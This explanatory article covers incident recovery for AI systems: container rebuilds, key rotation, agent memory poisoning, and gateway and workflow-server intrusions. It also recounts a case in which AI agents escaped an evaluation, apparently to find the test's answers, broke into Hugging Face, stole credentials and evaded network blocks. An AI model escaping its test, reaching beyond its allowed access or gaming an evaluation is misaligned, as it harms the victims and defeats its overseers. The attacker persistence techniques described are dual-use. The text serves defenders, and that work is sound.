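# Recovering an AI system after a compromise: rebuilding containers and auditing what the attacker may have changed

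## What a recovery has to cover: the parts of an AI system and the order of work

Recovery is the part of computer security that follows the discovery of an intruder. An organisation removes what the intruder left behind, restores the damaged parts to a state it can trust, and returns the service to its users. A foothold is anything an attacker leaves that gives continued access or influence after the first break-in, such as a hidden program, an extra user account or a copied password. An AI system offers more places for a foothold than an ordinary server because much of its behaviour is determined outside its program code, by the notes an AI agent keeps, the documents a model reads before it answers, and the model's own numerical parameters.

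### A company assistant as the example

For example, an employee at a mid-sized company might ask its staff assistant whether a customer's late order qualifies for a refund. The question goes to an agent, a program that lets a language model work through a task in several steps and call other software. The agent consults its memory, which holds notes from earlier conversations. It searches a document index of the company's policies and manuals for the passages closest in meaning to the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It also looks up the order in a database.

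The agent then sends all of this to a model. Refund questions go to a small model that the company runs itself and has fine-tuned (trained further) on past cases. Harder questions go to a large commercial model through an AI gateway, a service that passes requests to outside model providers and holds the keys to the company's accounts with them. The gateway, agent, index, fine-tuned model and database each run in a container.

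### What survives a restart, a re-creation and a new machine

A container is a running, isolated copy of an application. It starts from an image, the stored package of files the application needs. *Storage drivers*, part of the manual for the widely used container system Docker, describes an image as a stack of read-only layers, each holding only the differences from the layer below. Starting a container adds a thin writable layer on top. When the running program changes a file that belongs to the image, the storage software copies the file into the writable layer and changes the copy. The container then uses only the changed copy, and the original stays intact in the image. Deleting the container deletes its writable layer but leaves the image unchanged.

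An intruder who swaps a program file inside the agent's container changes only that container, so a new container from the same image starts with the original file. This works only if the image is clean and is the one the team intended to use. A tag such as "latest" can be pointed at a different image later, so it doesn't guarantee which image the team gets. A digest, which is a hash of the image's contents, identifies one exact image. By default, Docker also reuses any copy of the image already on the machine and downloads one only if none is there, so a container re-created on a machine the attacker controlled may get its files from that same machine.

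Restarting a container does less than re-creating it, and how much less depends on the software. Docker keeps a container's files on disk after it exits, unless the operator asked for automatic removal, so stopping and starting the same container brings the intruder's changes back. Kubernetes runs containers across a cluster (a group of machines under common management). According to Kubernetes' *Volumes*, a container that crashes there restarts with a clean state and loses every file it had created or modified.

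A company keeps its orders in a volume, storage that outlives the container, because the container's own layer is lost with each update. In an exercise in Docker's *Persisting container data*, the reader starts a PostgreSQL container with a volume, writes two records, deletes the container, and starts another with the same volume. Both records are still there. The second container needs no password setting, because the database software uses that setting only when it first creates a database. If a recovery team rebuilds the assistant's database container with a new password in the settings but re-attaches the old volume, the old password still works, which the team may not expect.

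The host is the physical or virtual machine that the containers run on. A bind mount links a folder on the host directly into a container, and Docker's *Storage* notes that programs on the host and in the container can both change its files. The Kubernetes equivalent, the hostPath volume, carries a warning that it can expose the host's credentials or the control channel for its containers. An intruder can use either to break out of the container or attack other parts of the cluster. Once an intruder has done so, running a clean container on the old host is not enough.

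The table shows what happens to an attacker's change in each place. Re-creation here means deleting the container (or, in Kubernetes, the Pod, a small group of containers that run together) and starting a new one from the image. The last column assumes a new host with an empty disk.

| Where the change sits | Restart | Re-creation | New host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writable layer, Docker | Survives | Gone | Gone |
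| Writable layer, Kubernetes | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Docker's memory-only storage (tmpfs) | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Kubernetes scratch volume (emptyDir) | Survives | Gone | Gone |
| Folder on the host (bind mount, hostPath) | Survives | Survives | Gone, unless someone copies the folder over |
| Named Docker volume on the host's disk | Survives | Survives | Gone, unless someone copies the volume over |
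| Persistent volume on network storage | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The image itself, in the store hosts download from | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A key the attacker has copied | Still works | Still works | Still works |

### The parts that carry an AI system's behaviour

In the example, the agent's memory, the document index and the orders are all stored on persistent volumes, so changes to them survive a container rebuild. How hard each is to clean depends a lot on who can normally write to it.

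Agent state is the stored memory, instructions and settings that shape what an agent does later. Developers write the instructions and settings. Kubernetes can supply them from a ConfigMap, a piece of configuration held by the cluster, which it always mounts read-only. An intruder confined to the agent's container cannot rewrite them, but one with sufficient rights over the cluster can. The agent itself writes to its memory all day based on what people tell it, so in practice everyone who can talk to the agent can write to its memory. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, includes a case study of an attack named MINJA, in which an ordinary user with no access to the memory store asks harmless-looking questions that lead the agent to record false reasoning. The agent retrieves that reasoning later, when somebody else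 asks about a particular patient or product.

Officially, only one program writes to the document index. It turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the passage's meaning. But the program processes whatever staff put in the company's folders, so anyone who can edit a policy page can indirectly change the index. In another of CoSAI's case studies, on recommendation systems, attackers changed what the system retrieved by altering only the descriptive tags on items.

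Model weights, the numbers set during training, should change only when the company trains or installs a new version. CoSAI advises deciding beforehand who may push new weights into production. Here too, an attacker might work more slowly, by influencing the training data. What users type may be used in later training, and the refund model learned from past cases.

Keys and tokens are secrets that prove an identity to another service, and tokens usually expire sooner. The gateway holds the providers' keys, and the agent holds a token for the database. The provider or the company's identity system issues these secrets. An attacker can exploit a key just by copying it, which leaves the original unchanged.

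These differences determine what "clean" can mean for each part. A file is known-good if it matches a reference the attacker could not have altered. Program files and weights change only at a release, so the company can keep a reference for them and treat any difference as suspect. A busy agent's memory changes every few minutes, so last week's copy lacks a week of legitimate notes, while today's copy mixes those notes with whatever the attacker planted. Separating the two requires provenance, a record of where each entry came from and who wrote it, which the company must have kept since before the break-in.

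### Containment, eradication and recovery

Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2012 guide to incident response described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In the guide's third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced the cycle with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), placing containment and eradication under Respond. They explain that response and recovery usually took a day or two in 2012, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. The revision lists outcomes to reach instead of detailed procedures, which change too often and vary too much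 between technologies for a fixed document.

Containment keeps the incident from spreading, for example by halting an infected container or moving a machine to an isolated network. Eradication removes what the attacker used to get in and stay in. The team deletes malware, disables breached accounts, and finds and fixes the vulnerabilities the attacker used. During recovery, the team restores clean backups, rebuilds systems, installs patches, changes passwords, and confirms that operation is back to normal. Nelson and colleagues think it may be necessary to replace the hardware of every compromised system if a highly sophisticated attacker's methods were never fully discovered.

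The boundaries between these stages are loose. In this scheme, disabling a breached account counts as eradication and changing a password counts as recovery, and recovery may begin while the response is still going on. Nelson and colleagues want the team to check a backup for signs of compromise before restoring from it, and to check the restored system again before it goes into production. They also want the team to search for footholds on systems that were only possible targets, since a superficial search can let the incident continue elsewhere indefinitely.

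All of this applies to the company assistant, but it doesn't cover how to handle a memory store in which every entry is a plausible English sentence. CoSAI builds on the NIST functions and adds measures for five designs: a basic language model, a model with memory, a RAG system, an agent, and an agent with RAG. The assistant is an agent with RAG and also has a memory, so most of the list applies to it. Containment may mean resetting memory, quarantining a document source or disabling the agent's tools. Eradication may mean removing poisoned data and recomputing the embeddings, or rolling a model back to an earlier version. For recovery, CoSAI recommends restoring or retraining from trusted baselines and testing the result before full release.

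A memory reset stops a planted note from taking effect, but resetting too soon can do harm by destroying the note as evidence. CoSAI therefore calls for forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model weights and the state of the vector database (the software that stores embeddings). It holds providers responsible for the robustness of the base model and the servers it runs on, and the organisations that use the model responsible for prompts, context, filtering and detecting problems. In the example, the company is responsible for nearly everything except the commercial model behind the gateway.

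The framework names the stores better than it explains how to clean them. In its sample playbook for memory attacks, the team isolates the agent's session, analyses the suspect content, compares it with earlier benign reasoning, and then deletes or relabels the bad records. Telling bad records from good ones is the hard part, and CoSAI gives no error rate for it. In the playbook for a poisoned index, people review the suspect items before anyone rebuilds the index, which is much less feasible for forty thousand documents than for forty.

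*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to set the scope, though it is based on the professional judgement of consultants at Deloitte Italy, not on data. The scope includes both what the attacker did and what was reachable from the compromised session: which documents the agent could retrieve, which tools it could invoke, and which other systems relied on its output. For the assistant, if the agent is compromised, the orders database and the index are in scope even if the logs show no access to them.

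### The order of work

Both frameworks give the broad order of containment, eradication and recovery. The detailed order depends on which parts can write to which, because cleaning a part is wasted effort while the attacker, or another part the attacker still influences, can compromise it again.

1. Contain the break-in and copy the evidence. Nearly every later step destroys something, beginning with the writable layer of each container the team deletes. The evidence also gives the best estimate of when the attacker arrived. The team needs that date to decide how much to rebuild and to choose a recovery point, the saved earlier version to which it restores a system or store.

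2. Rebuild the containers from clean images, and the hosts too if the attacker could have reached them. This comes before new keys because a new key placed in a container the attacker still controls is soon a stolen key.

3. Replace the keys and tokens. To revoke a key is to make it stop working; to rotate it is to issue a new one and revoke the old. Revoking can start much earlier, and CoSAI lists it among the containment measures. Only the replacements have to wait for clean containers.

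4. Audit the agent's memory, instructions and settings, and repair what is wrong. With the old database password still valid, an attacker could restore a planted note an hour after the team deleted it.

5. Check the document index, the training data and the model weights. Suppose the agent files its case summaries in a folder that feeds the index. An agent acting on a planted note would then fill the index with new bad documents, which is why its memory comes first. The influence also runs the other way, since an agent can read a planted passage and save it as a note, so the agent stays out of service until both stores are clean. Any retraining waits for the data, because a model retrained on poisoned cases can learn the same fault again.

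6. Test the whole system, then return it to service under observation. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that a changed prompt, filter or model version can alter behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas. The tests therefore have to cover the assistant's ordinary work as well as the attacker's route.

A late discovery can force the team to repeat earlier steps. If the team had dated the break-in to 20 March, but the memory audit in step 4 finds a note planted on 3 March, the team can no longer trust a recovery point from 10 March or an image the company built that week.

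## Why a patch leaves the attacker's changes in place

A patch replaces vulnerable code with a corrected version, so attackers can no longer get in through that flaw. It does not undo changes they made to other files, accounts or stored data, and it does not disable a key they have already copied. A patch is therefore enough by itself only if nobody exploited the flaw before it was applied. A rebuild still needs the patch, because the clean image must not contain the flaw.

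A patch can be narrow, as a 2026 fix to LiteLLM shows. LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway that could serve as the gateway in the company assistant. Two of its web addresses let a user test a connection to an outside tool before saving it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, those addresses ran whatever command the request contained and checked only that the caller had a valid gateway key, so anyone with a low-privilege key could run commands on the machine. According to GCVE's *GHSA-v4p8-mg3p-g94g*, a fuller copy of the same advisory, version 1.83.7 fixed this by requiring the administrator role for both addresses. The upgrade does not remove a login that an attacker added to the server the day before.

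The fix may not keep out every attacker who used the original flaw. LiteLLM's master key carries administrator rights, so an attacker who copied it before the upgrade would presumably pass the new check. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* also reports attacks through a separate login flaw in versions before 1.84.0, so a team that upgraded only to 1.83.7 would still be vulnerable.

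*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes three break-ins that Microsoft investigated, at a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow document system and a Kestra workflow server. It reports what the attackers did and left behind, but does not work through what an upgrade would have removed. The judgements about that here are inferences from how containers and the three products work.

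### LiteLLM: a login key, scheduled tasks and copied keys

Microsoft is highly confident that the attackers entered through the gateway's exposed web interface. They likely combined the flaw in the test addresses with one in Starlette, the web framework underneath LiteLLM. The Starlette flaw can let a caller get past the login.

The attackers first read the gateway's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. These can include the providers' keys, the master key, and the gateway database's address and password. They then used the database password to copy two tables from a PostgreSQL database hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud. One table held model settings, which could include provider keys. The other held virtual keys, which the gateway issues to its users so that they never handle a provider's key.

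They also installed software to mine cryptocurrency and took several measures to stay on the system. They added their own SSH key to the list that a service account accepts (SSH is the standard way to log in to a Linux machine remotely). They ran programs from hidden temporary files under names resembling system services, with loops that restarted the programs if they stopped. They also marked files as immutable, which prevents even an administrator from deleting them until someone clears the mark.

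The evidence on scheduled tasks is less clear. Gund and Maniath list new entries in cron, the Linux scheduler, among the footholds, but their step-by-step account describes only a rewrite that removed rival miners' entries. A recovery team would have to compare the schedule with a known-good copy, because looking for unfamiliar entries would miss a deletion.

Installing the new version inside the existing container, or directly on a server, replaces LiteLLM's own files but leaves the SSH key, the schedule and the hidden programs in place. Starting a new container from a newer image also discards the old container's writable layer, including any changes the attackers made there. Microsoft lists lasting access to the host among the attackers' aims but does not specify whether the service account belonged to the host or to a container. If it belonged to the host, the SSH key would have survived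 both kinds of upgrade.

The host may also be compromised, because the attackers loaded a module into the Linux kernel to speed up mining and set the immutable mark. Containers share the host's kernel, and by default Docker gives a container neither of the privileges these actions need. If the commands succeeded from inside a container, that container had unusual power over its host. The module would also stay loaded after the container was removed, until someone unloaded it or rebooted the machine.

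Upgrading would not have affected the copied keys. The new gateway would have connected to the same database and accepted the same virtual keys. Microsoft saw the attackers read that database and does not report that they wrote to it. But a gateway creates virtual keys, so its database account can normally write. A team would therefore do well to look for keys that nobody in the company issued. An upgrade also helps only if the release is clean, and attackers compromised LiteLLM releases in March and October 2026.

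### RAGFlow: a hook in the startup file

RAGFlow is open-source software that indexes documents and answers questions from them. It stores the provider keys of each tenant, which is a customer or team that shares the installation.

Microsoft is confident that the attackers here came through the exposed application but has low confidence about which flaw let them run code. Gund and Maniath list several published candidates, including faults in the handling of prompt templates, a document parser that could overwrite files, and a way for user code to escape its sandbox. The victim therefore could not have known which patch mattered. The only early sign came several days before the attackers ran any code, when the server fetched a web address they had supplied.

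Once inside, the attackers' program found RAGFlow's installation folder and wrote a hidden Python file there. It then altered a startup file, `api/__init__.py`, so that the hidden file loaded every time the service started. The hidden file was a hook, code that attaches itself to an existing function and runs along with it. It attached to the function that saves a tenant's model settings. When somebody entered a new provider key, the hook sent the attackers the key, the provider, the model name and the provider's address. It suppressed its own errors, so the settings page kept working even if the sending failed.

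The hook ran inside RAGFlow and needed no separate program, so a list of running processes would have looked normal. Microsoft saw no mining software or interactive session in this case.

According to Gund and Maniath, the change could survive a service restart as long as the altered files remained. The files would remain in Docker, but not after a crash in Kubernetes.

An upgrade inside the old container would probably have overwritten the startup file, since it is part of the application. The hook would then have stopped loading, but its file would have stayed on the disk. An upgrade that copied only the files that differ between two releases might have left the altered startup file in place. Replacing the container with a new one from a clean image would have removed both files, unless RAGFlow's program folder was a bind mount from the host. The attackers also wrote an SSH key inside the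 container, and Microsoft notes that the key's durability depends on the container's privileges, storage and separation from the host.

The stolen keys would have kept working after any of these upgrades. If a team had entered a replacement provider key in RAGFlow's settings while the hook was still active, the attackers would have captured that key too.

### Kestra: other containers' secrets and the application's own data

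Kestra runs workflows, which are sequences of automated tasks such as fetching files each night and loading them into a database. A company could use it to feed a document index. Workflows can include scripts, so anyone who can create a workflow can run code. *CVE-2026-49869*, an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source flaws, traces the flaw to a login check that looked only at the end of a web address and let some requests through. A stranger could then create workflows and run them as root, the Linux account with full privileges, inside Kestra's worker container. Versions 1.0.45 and 1.3.21 fix the check. Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers used this flaw.

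The container had access to the Docker socket, through which programs send commands to Docker. Gund and Maniath found that the attackers used it to list the running containers and read their environment variables, collecting cloud, database and provider secrets. The attackers then installed mining software. Later, another workflow downloaded a script, ran it without saving it as a file, and put the encoded output in Kestra's key-value store, which holds values that workflows will reuse. As a result, the theft left fewer files for an investigator to find.

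Upgrading Kestra would have fixed the flaw in its login, but it would not have helped the other containers, whose secrets the attackers now held and whose software had no flaw to patch. If the company assistant ran on the same host, those secrets would include the provider keys in the gateway's environment.

The malicious workflows and the stored output are application data, which an upgrade is supposed to preserve, so even a successful upgrade would probably carry them into the new version. Microsoft does not report that any of these workflows ran on a schedule, but a scheduled one could run again after the upgrade without anyone logging in.

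The attackers may also have used the socket to change the host. A program that can command Docker can usually start a new container with the host's disk attached and change any file on it. Microsoft reports that the attackers read other containers' settings through the socket. It does not report that they changed the host this way, but a team could not rule that out by inspecting Kestra's container alone.

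### Which action removes which leftover

The table applies the same reasoning to six kinds of leftover. Each column covers one action taken alone. "Patch" means replacing the vulnerable code in place, so an upgrade that starts a new container from a newer image counts as a patch plus a re-creation. New containers come from a clean image, and a new host starts with an empty disk. "Rotate keys" means replacing the keys the company already uses. "Restore state" means returning volumes and databases to a recovery point from before the break-in.

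| Leftover | Patch | Restart | Re-create container | Replace host | Rotate keys | Restore state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running process in a container | Stays, unless the upgrade restarts the container | Gone, unless something relaunches it | Gone | Gone | Stays | Stays |
| Altered application file in a container | Stays, unless the patch overwrites it | Stays in Docker, gone in Kubernetes | Gone | Gone | Stays | Stays |
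| File on a persistent volume | Stays | Stays | Stays | Gone only if the volume was on the old disk and nobody copies it | Stays | Gone |
| Attacker's SSH key in a host account | Stays | Stays | Stays | Gone | Stays | Stays |
| Stolen provider key | Still works | Still works | Still works | Still works | Stops working | Still works |
| Poisoned memory entry (a false note an agent will act on) | Stays | Stays | Stays | Gone only if the memory was on the old disk and nobody copies it | Stays | Gone, if the recovery point is older than the entry |

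Replacing the host, rotating the keys and restoring the state together cover all six rows. The patch doesn't reliably remove any of the changes in those rows, but without it the attackers can get back in the same way and make the same changes again.

Rotating every key the company knows about does not remove the attackers' SSH key. The attackers generated that key and added it to the list of keys the account accepts, so it stays valid until someone deletes the entry or discards the machine.

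A change left behind in one row can also restore a change the team removed in another. An attacker whose SSH key still works on the host can alter a new container's files minutes after the team starts it. A script on a volume can do the same if the application runs it at startup.

### Patched systems that stayed open: Fortinet and SharePoint

Ordinary software offers more evidence than AI systems do, because more organisations have had to clean up after the same attack. *Multiple FortiGate devices compromised with a persistent read-only access* (Mankowski, 2025), written for Austria's national computer emergency team, describes attacks on FortiGate, a Fortinet device that gives staff remote access to a company network. The attackers used three known flaws to get into the devices. They then created a symbolic link, a file-system entry that leads to another location, in the folder from which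 the device serves its language files. Anyone can read that folder without logging in, so anyone who knew where to look could use the link to read the device's file system, including its full configuration.

Fortinet's patches for the three flaws did not remove the link, so an owner could install every update and still have a device that strangers could read. The attacks may date back to 2023, but Fortinet did not publish its findings until April 2025. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems, counted several thousand compromised devices worldwide, and Mankowski gives a peak of up to 840 in Austria. These counts do not separate patched devices from unpatched ones, so they do not measure how often patching alone failed.

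Fortinet then released versions that delete the link, an unusual case of an update removing the attackers' foothold as well as the flaw. To do this, Fortinet had to know exactly what the attackers had left. The first protection was incomplete. Fortinet's *SSL-VPN Symlink Persistence Patch Bypass* (2026) disclosed that an attacker who had already broken into the device's file system through another flaw could get around it with specially built web requests. For three older product lines, Fortinet listed every version as affected and told owners to move to a fixed release. No update could undo the exposure of a configuration the attackers had already read.

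In the SharePoint attacks of July 2025, attackers stole keys from servers. SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, and many organisations run it on their own servers. Such a server uses machine keys to sign data that it sends to a user's browser and later accepts back. An attacker with the keys can forge signed data that the server will trust, and can use it to run code. Harris of the security firm watchTowr explained in Computer Weekly's *Patch ToolShell SharePoint zero day immediately says Microsoft* that an ordinary patch does not replace the stolen keys, so the organisation remains vulnerable after installing it.

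Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) called it critical to rotate the machine keys and restart the web server after the update. *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told organisations to rotate the keys both before and after the update, then restart. It also warned that attackers could add malicious modules to the web server's configuration files, and that these modules would load again at the restart unless someone first removed the entries by hand. RAGFlow's altered startup file worked in much the same way.

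Attackers were stealing machine keys again in 2026, through new flaws. In an alert of 14 July, CISA (2026) told organisations to find and remove any programs that harvest keys before rotating the keys, since attackers could otherwise steal the new ones too. The RAGFlow settings page presents the same problem, although the software in CISA's alert has no AI in it. For servers already compromised, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Remediation Guide for a Compromised SharePoint Environment related to CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771* sets out four steps in strict order: rebuild the server or restore it from a backup, install the update, replace the machine keys, and restart.

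### When a patch is enough

If nobody exploited the flaw before the patch was installed, there is nothing to remove and the patch is enough, but this is hard to confirm. Patching quickly makes an earlier break-in less likely but doesn't rule it out. In July 2025, attackers were already exploiting SharePoint when Microsoft released the full fixes, so even customers who installed them immediately may already have been compromised. Microsoft patched another SharePoint flaw on 14 July 2026. The Stack reports that by 20 July watchTowr was seeing attempts to exploit it on its decoy servers, with attackers taking the machine keys in a single request. An attack that brief may leave only a line in a log on the server.

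In June 2026 CISA issued a binding directive, BOD 26-04, that sets deadlines for US federal civilian agencies to fix flaws, based on four measures of risk. If a flaw meets all four, agencies must fix it within three days and, as CyberScoop reports, carry out a "forensic triage" to establish whether anyone has already compromised the system. *Patching Is Not Remediation. CISA Just Made That Federal Policy*, a post by the security vendor Elastio, quotes the agency's reason: "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor."

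The Kestra flaw came under these rules within months. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 2 September 2026, with a deadline of 5 September and a reference to the triage requirements, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-49869*. Patching and triage can conflict for software in containers, because an upgrade that replaces the container also discards the evidence needed for triage unless the team has copied it first.

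## Containing the break-in, keeping the evidence and deciding how much to rebuild

The team starts with measures that stop the attacker and destroy little evidence, such as cutting the network, because an attacker who is still connected can steal more keys while the team makes its copies. It then copies the evidence before upgrading, deleting, restarting or resetting anything. CoSAI's advice to copy before containment makes sense for a memory reset, which would erase the planted notes, but cutting the network leaves them in place. Cutting the network does end the attacker's open connections, so it is worth saving a list of them first, which takes a few seconds.

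### The first steps

For the company assistant, the order would be:

1. Cut network access. The team blocks all traffic into and out of the assistant's containers, apart from one route for the responders. In Kubernetes, a new blocking rule may or may not end connections that are already open, depending on the networking software, so the team has to check. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, recommends preparing for this by blocking outbound traffic by default on high-risk agent systems and giving them an independent emergency shutdown.

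2. Suspend the agents and the jobs waiting to run. An agent can act on a planted instruction even when no attacker is connected. The team stops the queue from handing out work but keeps its entries, since some may be the attacker's. In Kubernetes, suspending a scheduled job only prevents future runs. Suspending a job that is already running deletes its unfinished Pods, along with their memory and files.

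3. Stop writes to the shared stores. The team makes the agent's memory, the document folders, the index and the orders database read-only. It also stops the indexing program, which might otherwise add a planted page overnight. Automatic deletion of old backups should stop too. If the company keeps thirty days of backups and the attacker arrived three weeks ago, the last clean one will be gone in little more than a week.

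4. Copy whatever would disappear, starting with what disappears soonest.

| Evidence | What destroys it | How to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Process memory, including running programs and loaded keys | Stopping the process | Checkpoint the container or copy the host's memory |
| Agent context: the instructions, conversation, retrieved passages and tool results the model is working from | The end of the session, if the agent keeps its context only in memory | Export the session with the model's version and settings |
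| Kubernetes events, which record what the cluster started and stopped | Expiry, after an hour by default | Export them at once |
| Files in the writable layer | Deleting the container, or a crash in Kubernetes | Copy the container's files to another machine |
| Container logs | Deleting the container, or newer entries on a busy system | Copy them to another machine |
| Logs held by model and cloud providers | Expiry, sometimes within days or weeks | Download them and ask the provider to keep the rest |
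| Agent memory, document index and database | Later writes, and the cleanup itself | Take a snapshot of each volume |

The team should store the copies somewhere the attacker could not reach. Recording a hash of each copy, along with who made the copy and when, lets the team show later that nobody has altered it.

Routine cluster maintenance can destroy evidence. Administrators usually take a Kubernetes host out of service by draining it, which removes most of its Pods. Cordoning the host is safer because it only keeps new Pods from starting there. The team can also keep an affected Pod for examination by changing its labels so that the cluster no longer manages it as part of the service. The cluster then starts a replacement with the same flaw, unless the team sets the number of copies to zero after changing the labels.

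### Checkpoints and file comparisons

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a running container, including its processes, their memory and the files it has changed. Checkpointing usually relies on CRIU, a Linux tool that freezes a group of processes and writes their state to disk. Kubernetes saves the checkpoint as an archive on the host and leaves the container running. Docker's version is experimental and stops the container afterwards by default. An analyst can search the archive for commands and addresses, or start the copy on an isolated machine and watch what it does.

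The archive contains any keys the programs had loaded, so it needs as much protection as the keys. The team should also move it off the host quickly, since the attacker may control that machine. Programs that use a graphics processor, as the assistant's refund model probably does, are harder to checkpoint because they need extra tools, and a team should find this out in a drill. If a checkpoint fails, pausing the container is the next best option. Docker's pause command halts every process but leaves it in memory, which gives the team time to copy the host's memory.

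Comparing a container's files with its image is quicker. Docker's diff command lists every path added, changed or deleted since the container was created. In the RAGFlow break-in, it would have listed the hidden Python file as added and the startup file as changed, unless the program folder was a bind mount. Healthy containers write files too, so the list is most useful when compared with one from an unaffected container running the same image.

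The comparison doesn't cover volumes, and it won't show a file that the attacker created and then deleted. It would also have missed the script that Kestra's attackers ran without saving it to disk, though a copy of memory might have captured it. If the image was already compromised, the container will match it, so the team must verify the image separately. If the attacker controls the host, the command's output may be false, so the team should examine a copy of the disk on another machine.

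An immediate shutdown is still right if the attacker is deleting data or spreading in ways the network block can't stop. With forty identical containers, a team might checkpoint three and shut down the rest, at the risk of losing evidence that existed only in one of the others.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a public site where people share AI models and datasets. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test of their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the test's answers. The company announced the break-in on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a technical timeline on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the timeline's summary, and noze's *Hugging Face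 publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* goes through its details.

The agents got in through a malicious dataset that Hugging Face's processing workers opened. They read the workers' secrets, ran code on them, and gained full control of a host. According to noze, they then installed self-restarting programs on eleven hosts. One stolen credential, shared between systems, had administrator rights over several internal clusters because of an old setup error. The agents also obtained a key for signing identity tokens, which let them issue valid tokens. They joined a compromised host to the company's private network, reached 181 devices enrolled in it, and gained write access to source code.

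The agents took little customer content considering how far they got. Schneier quotes Hugging Face's finding that they accessed five datasets, which appear from their names and files to be linked to the test. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of a Register article, reports three partial datasets, based on a separate post-mortem. The agents read an internal database behind the dataset service but did not change it. Hugging Face reviewed its source code and found no unauthorised changes, and its published container images and packages matched the expected digests.

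The pace of the attack supports cutting the network first. noze reports a daily peak of 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July, an average of more than five a minute. If the team had spent an hour that day copying evidence with the network open, the agents would have had time for about 320 more actions. Two thirds of all the actions fell on that weekend. Several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts did not get a high enough priority. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

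Blocking only some network traffic would probably have failed. The agents sent their commands and stolen data through ordinary public services, including datasets on Hugging Face's own site, so blocking known malicious addresses would not have stopped them. When direct outbound traffic was blocked, they relayed it through a public application hosted on the site. The last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access.

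Hugging Face revoked the stolen keys before it knew who was responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and learned that it already had.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

To decide what to rebuild and which keys to replace, the team had to work out what the agents had done. The agents had directed the attack from a machine at another provider, which held some of the best evidence. Schneier quotes Hugging Face as saying it retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine during the response. The team matched those logs with records from its own workers and services and recovered about 17,600 actions, which it sorted into about 6,280 groups.

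Reading that many entries by hand was impractical, so the team used AI analysis agents. Hugging Face reports that the agents went through the whole log to build a timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. It estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

The team first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The material was full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

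The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, using a quantised version that stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, including the credentials in it, inside the company.

GLM-5.2 also helped to decode the stolen data, which the agents had split into pieces, compressed and encrypted before sending it out. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered once it had reproduced the encryption key. A team that relied on the simple search would not have known to replace the rest. Red Sky Alliance reports that the agents often left their encryption keys behind, which made parts of the investigation easier. If responders had wiped every affected machine at once, they might have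 destroyed the keys they needed to read their own logs.

Hugging Face recommends having a capable model vetted and ready on the organisation's own machines before an incident. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide on its site, explains how to set one up. The Cloud Security Alliance wants organisations to check that both their usual model and the fallback can analyse malicious code during a live response, because a model that summarises ordinary logs well may still refuse to analyse an attack script. In the company assistant's case, the commercial model behind the gateway would also be a poor choice because the gateway may be compromised and the logs may contain its keys.

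A fast analysis can still be inaccurate. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour using more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. It warned that its data had missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and that the volume had forced it to delegate much of the analysis to help that was often unreliable. Hugging Face's team faced a similar risk, although it could check its results against its own platform's records. A reasonable precaution is to have a person check the original log before an AI finding is used to take a system or key off the replacement list.

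Even a careful reconstruction covers only what the logs recorded, a limit the security company HiddenLayer notes in the published accounts. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that finding no bulk extraction in the logs does not prove that no data left. Hugging Face's network records can rule out that the attacker copied a whole database, which would take a lot of traffic, but they are much weaker evidence that no key was copied, since a key is only a few dozen characters long.

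### Why Hugging Face rebuilt a third of its infrastructure

The agents had scattered code from their test, a set of hacking exercises, across the systems they entered. Red Sky Alliance reports that this code closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine. Some resemblance is expected because code for a hacking exercise is attack code aimed at a practice target. Responders could not reliably tell which files were harmless leftovers, so they rebuilt any system they had doubts about.

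The responders rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean images. That fraction reflects how much of it they doubted, and the attacker may have had a working foothold on far fewer systems.

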